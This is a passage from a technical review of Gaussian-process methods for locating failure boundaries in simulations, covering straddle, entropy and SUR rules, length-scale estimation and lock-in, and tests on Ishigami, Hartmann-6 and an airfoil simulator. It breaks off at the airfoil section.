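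*An (ε,δ)-accurate level set estimation with a stopping criterion* (Ishibashi, Matsui and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why a scenario can have a high misclassification probability. The surrogate may have little data nearby, in which case a run there reduces the uncertainty and the search moves on. Or the true output may be close to the threshold, in which case the probability stays high after the run and the sampler may pick the same scenario repeatedly.

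One proposed rule scores each point by the smallest of three probabilities: that the output is above the threshold, that it is below, and that it lies outside a small margin around the threshold. With a margin of 0.1 on either side, A would score 0.05 and B 0.16, so the sampler would pick B. With a margin of 0.02, A would score 0.5, and the sampler would pick it and stay on the known boundary. The tester therefore has to choose a margin wide enough for the sampler to stop refining that boundary.

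In their tests, neither this rule nor straddle clearly beat the variance rule. They used three functions with 400 possible scenarios each, and impurity measurements from two silicon ingots. They set the surrogate's starting value equal to the threshold, so every scenario far from any data had a 50% chance of being on either side. With that setting, B's predicted value would be 0, its entropy would equal A's, and its straddle score would be 1.96. This starting value encourages exploration, which may be one reason the rules performed so similarly.

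Ngo and colleagues tried Thompson sampling instead of straddle in their box-based algorithm. This rule draws a random function from the surrogate and picks scenarios where that function is close to the threshold. If A and B were the only candidates, it would pick B in about 2% of draws. With either rule, the algorithm outperformed the alternatives on most of their problems.

*Actively Learning Joint Contours of Multiple Computer Experiments* (2025) warns that entropy-based searches can concentrate heavily on known boundaries. One alternative it tests takes candidates from the Pareto front of entropy and uncertainty, meaning those that no other candidate beats on both measures. A has the higher entropy and B the higher standard deviation, so both would be on the front.

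Straddle is still used more than 20 years after Bryan and colleagues proposed it. For example, *Physics-informed Bayesian optimization of high-order harmonic generation in gases* (2026) uses it to map where the output of a physics simulation crosses a chosen threshold.

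## A length-scale set too long

The straddle rule moves away from a known boundary only when the surrogate's standard deviation is large elsewhere, so it can keep refining that boundary if the estimated length-scale is too long. Most research on this error concerns optimization, which seeks the highest or lowest output, rather than finding boundaries.

### Confidence about untested scenarios

In the earlier comparison of scoring rules, candidate A lay on a known boundary and had a straddle score of 0.10. Candidate B lay in untested space and had a predicted value of 1, with the threshold at 0. Suppose that B's nearest sample is 0.3 away and returned an output of 1. Suppose also that the surrogate's prior mean, its prediction before any run, is 1, and that its variance before any run is 1. The sample agrees with the prior mean, so the predicted value at B is 1 for every length-scale. Only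 the standard deviation changes:

σ = √(1 − exp(−0.3² / ℓ²))

| Length-scale | Standard deviation at B | Failure probability at B | Straddle score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 16% | 0.96 |
| 0.3 | 0.80 | 10% | 0.56 |
| 0.49 | 0.56 | 4% | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.03% | −0.42 |

The data are the same in every row. With a length-scale of 0.1, the sample is three length-scales away and carries almost no information about B. With a length-scale of 1, the correlation between the outputs at the sample and at B is 0.96, so the surrogate treats B as nearly known.

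The sampler chooses B over A until the length-scale passes about 0.49. A longer length-scale would also lower A's score, but not below zero. Above about 0.55, B's score is negative, and the sampler never chooses B as long as the length-scale and the prediction at B don't change. Raising the weight in the straddle rule from 1.96 to 3 moves this limit to 0.87, so the sampler would still miss B if the estimated length-scale were 1.

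### Estimating the length-scale by maximum likelihood

The usual method is maximum likelihood, which picks the length-scale that makes the observed outputs most probable. Pramanick and Karvonen (2026), in *Lengthscale Estimation for the Gaussian Kernel and Deterministic Response Functions*, write it as a search for the ℓ that minimizes

**y**ᵀ K⁻¹ **y** + log det K

where **y** holds the outputs minus the prior mean and K is the table of covariances between the runs. They also give identities that make the formula easier to interpret. Put the runs in any order, and predict each one from those before it. If *eᵢ* is the error of the prediction for run *i* and *vᵢ* is the variance the surrogate gave it, the quantity to minimize equals

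Σ (eᵢ² / vᵢ + log vᵢ)

The first term is large when the surrogate's error was large relative to its predicted uncertainty, and the second when that uncertainty was larger than it needed to be. For a single run, their sum is lowest when the variance equals the squared error, so fitting by maximum likelihood means searching for a length-scale at which the predicted uncertainties match the actual errors.

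With two runs, the estimate can be worked out by hand. If the first run returned 1, the prior mean, and the second was at an input 0.3 away, the best length-scale makes the second run's standard deviation equal to the difference between the outputs. According to the table above, a difference of 0.80 gives a length-scale of 0.3, and a difference of 0.29 gives a length-scale of 1. A difference of 0.05 gives a length-scale of 6. If the outputs are identical, the estimate is infinite, and if they differ by 1 or more, it shrinks to zero.

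Length-scale estimates from small samples are unreliable. Two runs on opposite sides of a narrow failure region can return nearly the same output, and the estimated length-scale will then be very long. More pairs of runs reduce the effect of such a coincidence, but only if some of them fall where the output changes.

The surrogate uses one length-scale for the whole space, so when runs cluster in a smooth area, they also determine its uncertainty estimates everywhere else. No calculation on those runs can reveal that the output changes faster in a place the sampler has not visited.

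### Seeds that are too evenly spread

Spreading the seeds out evenly avoids clusters, but Zhang, Cole and Gramacy (2018) argue in *Distance-distributed design for Gaussian process surrogates* that it leaves too few close pairs, which biases the estimate towards long length-scales. Only close pairs can show that the output changes over short distances.

One common way to choose seeds, called maximin, makes the smallest distance between any two seeds as large as possible. In tests on random functions with known length-scales and two to six parameters, maximin seeds recovered the length-scales less accurately than purely random seeds for up to five parameters. With six, they were more accurate, probably because maximin pushes seeds into the corners of the space, and the distances between corners vary more in higher dimensions.

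Zhang and colleagues then chose seeds by the distances between them instead of by their positions. The distances follow a beta distribution that favors short to medium values, and its shape was tuned to the number of seeds and parameters. A second version also keeps the even coverage of a Latin hypercube. Both designs gave more accurate estimates of the length-scale than the standard designs.

Zhang and colleagues tested overall prediction accuracy by starting with eight seeds in two parameters and adding 56 runs with the variance rule. They repeated this 1,000 times for each seed design. Although the sampler re-estimated the length-scale after every run, the first eight seeds still affected the accuracy after all 64 runs. In the worst tenth of searches that began with a Latin hypercube or maximin design, the error did not improve even after many more runs. They explain that widely spread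 seeds produced long length-scales, which the variance rule then reinforced by sampling at the edges of the space. Searches from random seeds or from the new designs did far better.

They also tested the designs as starting points for optimization, on wavy functions with two, three and four parameters. Starting from the design that combines both aims led to lower minima than starting from a maximin, Latin hypercube or random design. Neither test involved a threshold, so the effect on finding failure boundaries is an inference. Since a Latin hypercube is also slightly less likely than a random design to miss a failure region, the combined design is a reasonable compromise.

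### Feedback between the estimate and the search

A length-scale estimate that is too long can persist because the sampler uses it to choose the runs that later update it. Suppose most of the seeds land where the output changes slowly. The surrogate predicts each of them well from the others, so the estimate is long. Distant scenarios then get low straddle scores, and the sampler stays near the boundary it has already found. If the output also changes slowly there, the surrogate predicts the new runs well too, and the estimate stays long.

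Pramanick and Karvonen prove that the length-scale estimate grows without limit for some very smooth functions, including bandlimited functions, which contain no oscillation faster than a fixed frequency. For bandlimited functions, the maximum-likelihood estimate eventually grows at least as fast as the square root of log *n*, where *n* is the number of runs. Estimates from cross-validation, which predicts each run from the others, grow at least as fast. The proof makes no assumption about where the runs are, so it also applies if they all cluster in one spot.

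The result covers functions of one parameter and a squared-exponential kernel. The growth it guarantees is slow, because the square root of log *n* only doubles between 10 runs and 10,000. In a test with a few hundred runs, a poor early estimate is probably a bigger danger than this slow growth. A long length-scale is also not necessarily a mistake for such smooth functions, since in principle their values in one small interval determine them everywhere. That may not hold for a simulator whose output is flat in one area and drops sharply in another.

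A steep boundary has the opposite effect. If two runs 0.05 apart return 1 and 0.2, the two-run calculation gives a length-scale of about 0.05. The standard deviation is then close to 1 almost everywhere, and B's straddle score is back to 0.96. Every other untested scenario with the same predicted value has that score too.

This prevents lock-in but can use up the budget. In a unit square where the surrogate predicts 1 throughout, bringing every score below A's 0.10 would take an even grid of roughly 200 runs, compared with fewer than 20 at a length-scale of 0.3. Many of the extra runs would land in flat areas where a longer length-scale would have been accurate.

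The two effects may partly correct each other. Runs at a steep boundary shorten the estimated length-scale and send the sampler into flat areas, where further runs lengthen it again. The risk of lock-in is greater when the first boundary found has a gentle slope, because runs there support a long length-scale while the sampler has not yet visited a second, steeper boundary.

### An optimizer that misses the highest peak

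Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2019) show in *No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Hyperparameters* how an overestimated length-scale can trap a search. Bayesian optimization uses a surrogate to look for the highest output in few runs. The hyperparameters are the kernel's settings, including the length-scale. Their sampler follows the GP-UCB rule and runs the scenario with the highest μ + *w*σ, where *w* is a weight.

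This rule is closely related to straddle. Wherever the surrogate predicts an output above the threshold, the straddle score is 1.96σ − μ plus a constant, so straddle ranks scenarios there exactly as GP-UCB would if it were searching for the lowest output with a weight of 1.96 on σ. After finding a failure, however, GP-UCB would continue towards the worst failure, while straddle would follow the boundary.

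The test function has one parameter and is almost a straight line except for a single bump, which contains its highest point. The function's true length-scale is 0.1. Berkenkamp and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten random starts, each consisting of two random runs. Because the surrogate's confidence intervals were too narrow to contain the bump, the sampler settled at a lower peak elsewhere and kept running scenarios there.

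Berkenkamp and colleagues tried to prevent this by using a strong prior toward short length-scales and averaging over many plausible length-scales instead of relying on one best estimate. The sampler still overestimated the length-scale by a factor of about two. In the example with candidates A and B, doubling the length-scale from 0.3 to 0.6 would lower B's score from 0.56 to −0.08, enough to stop exploration there.

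They attribute the failure to the model, not the method of estimation. Functions drawn from a Gaussian process with an ordinary kernel vary at about the same rate everywhere. A nearly straight line with one bump is very unlikely under that model, so runs on the straight part are strong evidence for a long length-scale. An isolated failure region in an otherwise smooth space has the same shape, with a dip instead of a bump.

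### Shrinking the length-scale during the search

Berkenkamp and colleagues propose shortening the length-scale as the search goes on, regardless of the data. In the simplest version, the sampler divides its initial guess by a factor *g* that grows with the number of runs. In a more practical version, it re-estimates the length-scale after each run and divides the estimate by *g*. The shorter length-scale raises the standard deviation again in places the sampler had ignored, so the search eventually returns to them. The method also gradually raises the surrogate's limit on the function's complexity, which widens the confidence intervals further.

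The sampler stays stuck for most of its budget if *g* grows too slowly, and never stops exploring if *g* grows too fast. Berkenkamp and colleagues set the growth rate using regret, the difference between the highest possible output and a run's output. The user chooses how fast the total regret may grow. When the estimated total falls below that allowance, the sampler shortens the length-scale and explores more.

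They prove that if *g* and the complexity limit grow without bound, but slowly enough, the average regret per run tends to zero. The sampler therefore finds outputs arbitrarily close to the highest one without knowing the true length-scale. On the function with the bump, the new method found near-optimal scenarios almost as quickly as a sampler given the correct settings.

Shrinking the length-scale after it is already short enough leads to extra exploration. For a squared-exponential kernel with *d* parameters, halving the length-scale multiplies the bound on how much the runs can reveal about the function by 2^*d*, which is four with two parameters and 64 with six. There is more to learn, so the sampler needs more runs. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore suggest smaller steps in higher dimensions. With six parameters, an earlier method that halves the length-scale would instead divide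 it by only 1.12 each time.

Some of this exploration serves no purpose. In another test, they tuned four settings of a program that recognizes handwritten digits. The ordinary estimate correctly gave long length-scales to two settings that hardly affected the result. All the methods found good settings quickly, but the new ones explored more.

The search can also fail when the length-scale is correct. In a third test, Berkenkamp and colleagues gave GP-UCB the true length-scale but set the complexity limit to 0.25 when the true value was 4. The confidence intervals were again too narrow, and the search failed to converge.

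All of these experiments concern optimization. A boundary search could also shrink the length-scale, but regret would be the wrong basis for deciding how fast. An optimizer may lose something each time it runs a scenario with a poor output, whereas a tester who runs a scenario far from any boundary wastes only that run. A tester could therefore shrink the length-scale faster than an optimizer that is trying to keep its total regret low.

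### When the output variance is also an estimate

Samplers often estimate the variance *s*² from the data along with the length-scale. Bull (2011), in *Convergence rates of efficient global optimization algorithms*, proves that estimating the variance can by itself prevent an optimizer from ever finding the minimum. His result concerns expected improvement, a rule that picks the scenario with the largest average gain over the best output so far.

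Bull studies samplers that keep the length-scales within fixed limits and estimate the variance by maximum likelihood. He shows that for any such sampler there is a smooth function on which, with probability as close to 1 as desired, the search never gets within some fixed distance of the minimum. The theorem covers kernels of limited smoothness, such as the Matérn family, but not the squared-exponential kernel.

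Bull builds the function from one that is 0 over part of the space and rises to a plateau of 1 elsewhere. A sampler looking for low values eventually stops visiting the plateau. Bull then places a narrow dip to −1 in a part of the plateau that the sampler is very unlikely to have visited. The sampler gets the same results as before, so it never finds the dip.

The sampler stops placing runs on the plateau because the variance estimate shrinks too fast. For a fixed length-scale, the estimate is a bounded quantity divided by the number of runs. The surrogate's standard deviations shrink with it, even where there are no data. This would also affect straddle. If the prior standard deviation fell from 1 to 0.5, B's score would be at most −0.02, however short the length-scale.

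Bull gives two remedies. One is to leave out the division by the number of runs, which restores convergence. The other is to give each step a small probability of choosing its scenario at random, which also improves the guaranteed speed of convergence. Random runs are easy to add to a boundary search, but if one run in ten is random, a failure region that fills 1% of the space gets a random run only once in every 1,000 runs on average.

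### Guarantees for boundary searches

The results on boundaries are less complete. Gotovos, Casati and colleagues published an algorithm called LSE in 2013. *Robust Super-Level Set Estimation using Gaussian Processes* (Zanette, Zhang and Kochenderfer, 2018) describes it as a refinement of straddle with a convergence guarantee. LSE uses confidence intervals to label scenarios as above or below the threshold during the search. A label is correct if the interval lies entirely on one side of the threshold and contains the true output.

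Guarantees based on confidence intervals depend on the kernel. Berkenkamp and colleagues use a standard result for such intervals, which assumes that the function has limited complexity under the kernel in use. Their example shows what happens when the length-scale is wrong. With a length-scale of 0.3, the 95% interval at B runs from −0.56 to 2.56, so B's label is undecided. With a length-scale of 1, the interval runs from 0.42 to 1.58, and the algorithm would label B as passing. If B actually fails, an algorithm that treats this label as final has no reason to run B and find the error.

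Zanette and colleagues offer a guarantee that doesn't require a correct kernel. Their algorithm, RMILE, searches for the region where the output exceeds a threshold. It scores each scenario by how much a run there should enlarge the area that the surrogate places above the threshold with high confidence. If that score is lower than a small multiple of the surrogate's standard deviation at that scenario, RMILE uses the multiple instead, so every scenario that is still uncertain has a positive score.

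With noisy outputs and a finite grid of scenarios, RMILE would provably run every scenario infinitely often if the search never ended, however badly the model fits. The proof works for any acquisition function whose score shrinks to zero as the standard deviation does and never falls below some increasing function of the standard deviation.

Straddle meets the first condition but not the second, since B scores −0.42. A simple fix is to score each point by its straddle score or, say, a tenth of its standard deviation, whichever is larger. With a length-scale of 1, B would then score 0.03, and the sampler would choose B once the standard deviation at A and everywhere else along the known boundary had fallen below about 0.015. The standard deviation at A starts at 0.05, so A would need about 11 times as much data if noise were the only source of uncertainty.

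The guarantee therefore rules out permanent lock-in but not a very long delay. The multiples Zanette and colleagues used ranged from one in a hundred down to one in ten billion. Their proof also assumes that the kernel stays fixed, whether or not it is correct, so it doesn't cover a sampler that re-estimates the length-scale after each run.

One test compared RMILE with and without the extra term on a function with several peaks, using a grid of 900 scenarios and three random seeds. The version with the term did better, especially when the real noise was ten times the assumed level. RMILE also had higher F1 scores than straddle and LSE on two functions, one of which was the winding function used by Bryan and colleagues, but with a different threshold.

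In both of those comparisons, however, a first scenario above the threshold was fairly easy to find. RMILE then expanded the region it had found before exploring far from its samples, while straddle and LSE spread their early runs more widely. With a small budget, RMILE could therefore miss a second region that straddle would have found, even though only RMILE is guaranteed to reach it eventually.

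## Test functions with several separate failure regions

Cole and colleagues measured sensitivity instead of overall accuracy on three test functions, each with at least two small, separate failure regions. Their sampler was among the best methods on all three, although it used the entropy rule, which had done worse than random choice on two of the functions Bryan and colleagues tested. This is probably partly because of how the sampler searches for the highest score.

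| Function | Parameters | Failure regions | Share of the space that fails | Seeds | Total runs | Chance that no seed fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branin-Hoo | 2 | 2 | 0.97% | 10 | 30 | 91% |
| Ishigami | 3 | 6 | 0.01% | 30 | 200 | 99.7% |
| Hartmann-6 | 6 | 2 | 0.11% | 60 | 500 | 94% |

The last column is calculated as if the seeds were independent. Cole and colleagues repeated each search 30 times. In most searches no seed failed, so the sampler had to use passing runs to estimate where the output was approaching the threshold. This is possible because all three functions are smooth.

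The Ishigami function is

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = sin x₁ + 5 sin² x₂ + 0.1 x₃⁴ sin x₁

with each parameter running from −π to π. A scenario fails if the output is below −10.244. The lowest possible output is −10.74, which the function reaches at six points, all with x₃ at its minimum or maximum. The six failure regions therefore lie flat against two faces of the space, and none extends inwards by more than 0.65% of the range of x₃. A rule that oversamples the edges, normally a fault, has an advantage here.

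### Rules that score one scenario at a time

Three of the six rival rules, like the entropy rule, use only the predicted value and standard deviation at the scenario they are scoring. One is targeted mean squared error (tMSE), which Lyu and colleagues also tested. The other two are EGRA, short for efficient global reliability analysis, and a rule known by the name of its first author, Ranjan. Bect, Ginsbourger and colleagues (2010), in *Sequential design of computer experiments for the estimation of a probability of failure*, show that both come from one formula:

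score = E[max(0, (κσ)^δ − |f(x) − t|^δ)]

Here E is the average over the surrogate's distribution for the output f(x), *t* is the threshold, and κ sets the width of a band around *t*. EGRA uses δ = 1 and Ranjan uses δ = 2. If two scenarios have the same probability of failing but one has ten times the standard deviation, its score is ten times as high under EGRA and a hundred times as high under Ranjan.

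In the earlier example, candidate A is on the known boundary and candidate B is in untested space. With κ = 2, EGRA scores A at 0.06 and B at 0.92, while the Ranjan criterion scores them at 0.008 and 2.4, so both select B. If B's standard deviation then shrinks and nothing else changes, EGRA switches back to A once that standard deviation falls below about 0.38. The Ranjan criterion switches back only below about 0.29, so it explores for longer.

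### Rules that average over the space

The other three rival methods score a scenario by how much running it should reduce uncertainty across the whole space. The best known is stepwise uncertainty reduction (SUR). One version measures uncertainty as the average of p(1 − p) over all scenarios, where p is the probability that the output lies above the threshold. For each candidate, it calculates how each possible output would change p everywhere, and from that the expected average after the run. It then runs the candidate with the lowest expected average.

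The second rule, tIMSE, averages the surrogate's variance, with more weight on scenarios whose predicted value is close to the threshold. The third, CLoVER, comes from *Contour location via entropy reduction leveraging multiple information sources* (Marques, Lam and Willcox, 2018). It uses the entropy of three possible outcomes, which are that the output is below, inside or above a band around the threshold. CLoVER picks the run that should lower the average of this entropy the most.

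Averaging should counter lock-in because a well-mapped boundary has little uncertainty left to remove. The surrogate already labels most scenarios on either side of A with confidence. Suppose a run at A would settle the remaining uncertainty in 0.1% of the space. Since p(1 − p) is never more than 0.25, its average over the space would fall by at most 0.00025. If a run at B would settle 1% of the space, where p(1 − p) is 0.13, the average would fall by 0.0013. The averaging rule therefore selects B, even though the entropy at A is higher.

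This advantage depends on the surrogate assigning enough uncertainty to B. With the previous section's length-scale of 1, which was too long, the surrogate gave B a failure probability of 0.03%, and a run there would lower the average by only about 0.000003.

Bect, Bachoc and Ginsbourger (2016), in *A supermartingale approach to Gaussian process based sequential design of experiments*, prove that the average uncertainty under SUR tends to zero if the simulator's output is a random draw from the Gaussian process in use. Under that assumption, SUR doesn't get stuck forever, even though it looks only one run ahead. The proof doesn't cover cases where the kernel is wrong. They also point out that evenly spread runs that eventually fill the space converge too, so the proof gives no reason to expect SUR to be faster than such runs.

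Tests show an early advantage. *Sequential design of computer experiments* compared several rules on a standard reliability problem with two parameters, four ways to fail and a failure probability of about 0.4%. Each rule started from ten seeds and ran 100 times. The table gives the average number of further runs before the estimated failure probability came within a given error and stayed there.

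| Rule | Within 10% | Within 3% | Within 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUR, 500 points | 16.1 | 25.7 | 36.0 |
| SUR, 10 points | 19.4 | 28.1 | 35.4 |
| tIMSE, narrow band | 16.6 | 26.5 | 37.3 |
| Ranjan, κ = 2 | 17.0 | 27.1 | 36.8 |
| EGRA, κ = 2 | 18.9 | 28.3 | 37.7 |
| Misclassification probability | 21.0 | 29.2 | 36.4 |

Misclassification probability, which always picks the same scenario as entropy, needed five more runs than SUR for a rough estimate but almost no extra runs for a precise one. The second row shows a version of SUR that both averages over and chooses its next run from only the ten scenarios with the most uncertain labels. This version lost most of SUR's early advantage. Averaging over more scenarios therefore helped SUR find the failures but didn't help it refine the boundary.

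Misclassification probability may have done better here than in the tests by Bryan and colleagues because every rule chose from a fixed pool of 30,000 random scenarios. Only about 120 of them fail, so few scenarios can lie close to the boundary, and the rule soon has to sample elsewhere.

A sampler with an averaging rule can move on from a boundary it has located. Marques and colleagues used one such sampler, CLoVER, to find where a chemical reactor becomes unstable as one parameter changes, combining a full simulation with an approximation that takes less computation. After locating the transition, CLoVER ran the approximation eight more times, which was enough to conclude that other transitions in the range were unlikely.

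They also warn that a sampler that concentrates on a small area may miss separate parts of a boundary. To guard against this, they set the half-width of CLoVER's band to two standard deviations, although one standard deviation gave slightly better results in their test. However, the test was an easy one that used the Branin-Hoo function with a threshold of 80, which puts about 26% of the space in the target set, and all the rules performed similarly. Cole and colleagues used the same function with a threshold of 206.

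### Integration points and small regions

No formula gives these averages exactly, so the sampler estimates them from a finite set of scenarios, called integration points. If none of these points lies in or near a small region, a run that would settle whether failures occur there does not improve the calculated average.

Cole and colleagues gave CLoVER 1,000 integration points for each function. About ten would fall in the failure regions of Branin-Hoo and about one in those of Hartmann-6. For Ishigami, the expected number is 0.1, so about nine in ten such sets would have no point in any of its six failure regions. CLoVER also chose its runs from a fixed set of 1,000 candidates, which for Ishigami would usually contain no failing scenario either.

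Integration points outside an undiscovered failure region can still help the sampler find it. Early in a search, the surrogate's predictions are uncertain over a wide area around the region, and many points fall in that area. Later, the surrogate predicts success with little uncertainty over most of the area, and the small pocket that remains uncertain may fall between the points.

Using more points improved the results on both functions. With only 100 points on Branin-Hoo, CLoVER had lower sensitivity for most of the search and a much larger error in the estimated volume of the failure regions. On Ishigami, raising the number from 1,000 to 10,000 improved the results significantly, whichever way the sampler maximized the score.

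Increasing the number of integration points to 10,000, with the usual candidate set, raised the time CLoVER needed to choose the runs for one Ishigami search from 18 minutes to 32. The entropy rule, which needs no integration points, took about six seconds. On Hartmann-6, CLoVER took seven hours with 1,000 points, and the entropy rule took just over four minutes. But seven hours for 440 choices is about a minute per run, which hardly matters if each simulation takes hours.

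A sampler can also place its integration points more selectively. KrigInv, the software Cole and colleagues used for every competing method except CLoVER, spreads the points evenly with a Sobol sequence by default, according to RDocumentation. An example in KrigInv's *integration_design* documentation instead draws 5,000 random candidates and selects 200 points, favouring places where the surrogate's predictions are uncertain. This puts more points in an uncertain pocket, but if the surrogate underestimates the uncertainty in a region, that region will get even fewer points than with the Sobol sequence.

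### A climb from the best of a few candidates

Besides its maximum along the predicted boundary, the entropy score has lower peaks in untested areas where the threshold is just within the range of plausible outputs. Cole and colleagues choose each run as follows:

1. The sampler draws a new Latin hypercube of candidates, ten per parameter. That makes 20 candidates on Branin-Hoo and 60 on Hartmann-6.
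2. It calculates the entropy at each candidate and keeps the best one.
3. From there, it climbs uphill to a nearby peak, using a standard optimization method.
4. The simulator runs the scenario at that peak.

With so few candidates, the climb often ends at a lower peak. Cole and colleagues illustrate this on a two-parameter function after 20 runs. Climbing from all 20 candidates found the highest peak, but climbing from only the best one led to a different scenario with a slightly lower score. They accept the lower score because the coarse first step tends to pick out wide areas of high uncertainty.

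The example with A and B shows why that can help. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.05 all along the known boundary and the output changes by 5 per unit of distance. The entropy there exceeds B's 0.63 only within 0.01 of the predicted boundary. If the boundary has length 1 in a unit square, this high-scoring strip covers 2% of the space. Twenty random candidates all miss the strip 67% of the time, so the sampler often starts its climb in an untested area like the one around B. Among 1,000 candidates, about 20 fall in the strip, so the sampler returns to the known boundary almost every time.

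Using fewer candidates works best when the known boundary is short. If the boundary were ten times as long, the strip around it would cover 20% of the square, and all 20 candidates would miss the strip only about 1% of the time. That may be why reducing the candidates from 1,000 to 31 didn't fix the entropy rule's poor performance in the tests by Bryan and colleagues, where the boundary wound through the whole space.

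Cole and colleagues kept the entropy rule and changed only how the sampler maximized it. On the Ishigami function, a small candidate set followed by a local search clearly beat both a fixed set of 1,000 candidates and a new set of 1,000 at every step. CLoVER's results there changed little with the maximization method.

The comparison doesn't separate the effect of using fewer candidates from the effect of the climb, because neither version with 1,000 candidates included a climb. On the Ishigami function, the climb may matter more. It can end exactly on a face of the space, where all six failure regions lie, whereas a random set of 1,000 scenarios usually contains none that fail. Isolating the benefit of a coarse first step would require comparing climbs from the best of 30 candidates with climbs from the best of 1,000.

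Thorough maximization also hurt in Yeh's tests, where climbing from several starting points did much worse than choosing from a fixed random pool.

### Results on the three functions

On Branin-Hoo, the entropy rule and CLoVER did better early on, but all the methods had similar sensitivity by the end of the 30 runs. The entropy rule estimated the volume of the failure regions about as accurately as the averaging rules and better than the other rules that score one scenario at a time.

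On Ishigami, Ranjan had higher average sensitivity than the entropy rule after 200 runs, but a far larger error in the estimated volume. Its surrogates probably labelled many passing scenarios as failing, which raises both sensitivity and the volume estimate. Even so, Ranjan missed fewer failing scenarios, which is what matters most for lock-in. Its heavier weight on the standard deviation may have helped by keeping samples away from known boundaries for longer and by drawing them to the edges. SUR and tIMSE performed very poorly on the six tiny regions, and CLoVER also performed poorly.

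The entropy rule had its clearest success on Hartmann-6. It reached high sensitivity much more consistently than its rivals, and its volume error was nearly ten times smaller. Cole and colleagues attribute this to its exploration of the space. A version that chose runs in batches performed about as well on all three functions, using batches of five on Branin-Hoo and ten on the other two.

These results support the whole procedure more than the entropy formula, because the samplers differed in more than their scoring rules. Most of the other samplers used different software to fit the surrogate and a genetic algorithm to maximize the score, while CLoVER chose from a fixed set of candidates. On Branin-Hoo, the entropy rule with a fixed set of 1,000 candidates performed much like CLoVER. The entropy formula was also criticized in later work on an airfoil simulation.

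### Evenly spread runs miss more regions

Adaptive sampling itself does not seem to cause missed regions, since evenly spread runs did worse when Cole and colleagues compared the two on Ishigami. They used an easier threshold, at which about 0.1% of the space fails. One surrogate used a Latin hypercube of 200 runs, and the other used 30 seeds and 170 runs chosen by the entropy rule. Over 50 repetitions, the evenly spread runs often missed some of the failure regions and gave much lower sensitivity. The adaptive runs identified most of the failing scenarios and nearly all of the passing ones.

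An evenly spread sample can't get stuck refining one failure boundary, so when it misses a region, the most likely cause is too few runs near the failures. If each random run has a 0.1% chance of landing in a failure region, 200 runs will all miss it about 82% of the time. The adaptive sampler concentrates its runs where the output is close to the threshold, which on a smooth function leads it towards several regions.

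Cole and colleagues then used both kinds of surrogate to estimate failure probabilities with 1,000 runs in total. They fitted the surrogate to the first 200 runs on Ishigami, or the first 500 on Hartmann-6, and used the rest mainly where it predicted failure. The surrogates fitted to evenly spread runs predicted few failures or none, which led to estimates of zero. The adaptive surrogates gave estimates centred on the true values, about 2 in 10,000 for Ishigami and 1 in 100,000 for Hartmann-6.

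They also applied the method to a NASA simulation of a rock hitting a spacesuit, where one run took 18 hours on ten processor cores. The 200 adaptive runs were farther apart than those of a comparison design of the same size, so they had not all clustered in one spot. But the comparison design followed the expected distribution of the four parameters, which concentrates runs near typical values. Nobody knows how many failure regions the simulation has, so the wider spread is only weak evidence that the sampler found them all.

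### Too much exploration with many parameters

Ngo and colleagues warn of the opposite danger in problems with dozens or hundreds of parameters. Two random points in a unit cube are typically about 0.6 apart with two parameters and 5.8 apart with 200. With so many parameters, most scenarios are far from every run, so the standard deviation is high almost everywhere and straddle scores become nearly constant. Straddle performed much like random sampling on many of their problems, even with length-scales adjusted for the number of parameters. On two problems with 1,000 parameters, its sensitivity was almost zero.

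Their box-based algorithm, TRLSE, limits exploration by keeping most of the search inside the boxes, or trust regions. It starts with between 40 and 200 boxes in the main tests, each centred on a random scenario, and repeats these steps:

1. Each box moves its centre to the scenario inside it whose predicted value is closest to the threshold.
2. The box grows if the range of plausible outputs inside it is centred on the threshold, and shrinks if that range is well above or below it. In the main tests, a box could grow by up to 76% in one step or lose about three quarters of its volume.
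3. A Gaussian process for each box learns only from runs inside the box and just outside it.
4. If a box falls below half its starting volume, the algorithm discards it. It places a new one where a straddle score for the space outside the boxes is highest, and runs the scenario at its centre.
5. The algorithm calculates straddle scores inside all the boxes and runs the scenario with the highest one.

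At the end, the local surrogates label scenarios inside the boxes and a global surrogate labels the rest.

Ngo and colleagues compared TRLSE with random sampling, plain straddle and a neural network method on eight problems with 10 to 1,000 parameters, repeating each search ten times. TRLSE's F1 score, averaged over the whole search, was significantly better than those of all three other methods on six problems. Its final F1 score was the best on five problems and tied with the neural network method's on another.

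Exploration still mattered. Placing new boxes at random instead of by the global score barely changed the results with 10 parameters but made them much worse with 100. In a two-parameter example, the algorithm gave up some refinement of the known boundary by discarding boxes close to it. Five of the new boxes landed on a central stretch of the boundary that it had missed, and sensitivity rose from 0.75 to 0.89 in that one step.

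Their error bound for the space outside the boxes also depends on the number of boxes ever placed, not the total number of runs. It shrinks as new boxes are added, so it stops improving if every box settles on a known boundary.

The same bound gets worse if the algorithm maximizes the global score poorly, whereas Cole and colleagues found an advantage in settling for lesser peaks. The bound assumes that the simulator's output is a random draw from the Gaussian process, so the surrogate's uncertainty is accurate, while settling for a lesser peak helps most when the surrogate is overconfident.

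The size of the target sets may also explain why the two groups worry about opposite faults. In seven of Ngo and colleagues' eight problems, the target set filled 20% to 24% of the space. A sampler soon finds part of such a large set, so most of the remaining work is refinement. Missing a separate region that fills 0.1% of the space would lower sensitivity by only half a percentage point.

The eighth problem, a car design with 124 parameters, had a target set of 3.3%. Ngo and colleagues raised its threshold until random sampling scored close to zero. Of the eight, this problem was the most like a search for rare failures, and plain straddle beat TRLSE on it by both measures.

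## An airfoil simulation

In the tests by Cole and colleagues, the entropy rule did well with a search that often stops at a local maximum of the score. Booth, Renganathan and Gramacy (2024), in *Contour Location for Reliability in Airfoil Simulation Experiments using Deep Gaussian Processes*, explain why searching for the global maximum tends to cluster the runs. They change the selection rule, and they also change the surrogate because an ordinary Gaussian process fits poorly when the output is flat in some places and steep in others.

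### The simulator and a simpler test function

The simulator computes the flow of air around the RAE-2822 airfoil, a standard wing cross-section, at 70% to 90% of the speed of sound. Shock waves can form at these speeds, so the output may change abruptly. The seven parameters are the angle of attack (the tilt of the wing against the airflow), the speed, the Reynolds number (the ratio of inertial to viscous forces in the air) and four measures of the wing's shape. A scenario fails if the ratio of lift to drag is below 3, because such a wing wastes fuel. One run takes 20 to 30 minutes on a single processor, or about 150 seconds on eight.

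To explain the method, Booth and colleagues use what they call the plateau function. With two parameters, it is

f(x₁, x₂) = 2Φ(√2(−4 − 3(x₁ + x₂))) − 1, with both parameters from −2 to 2

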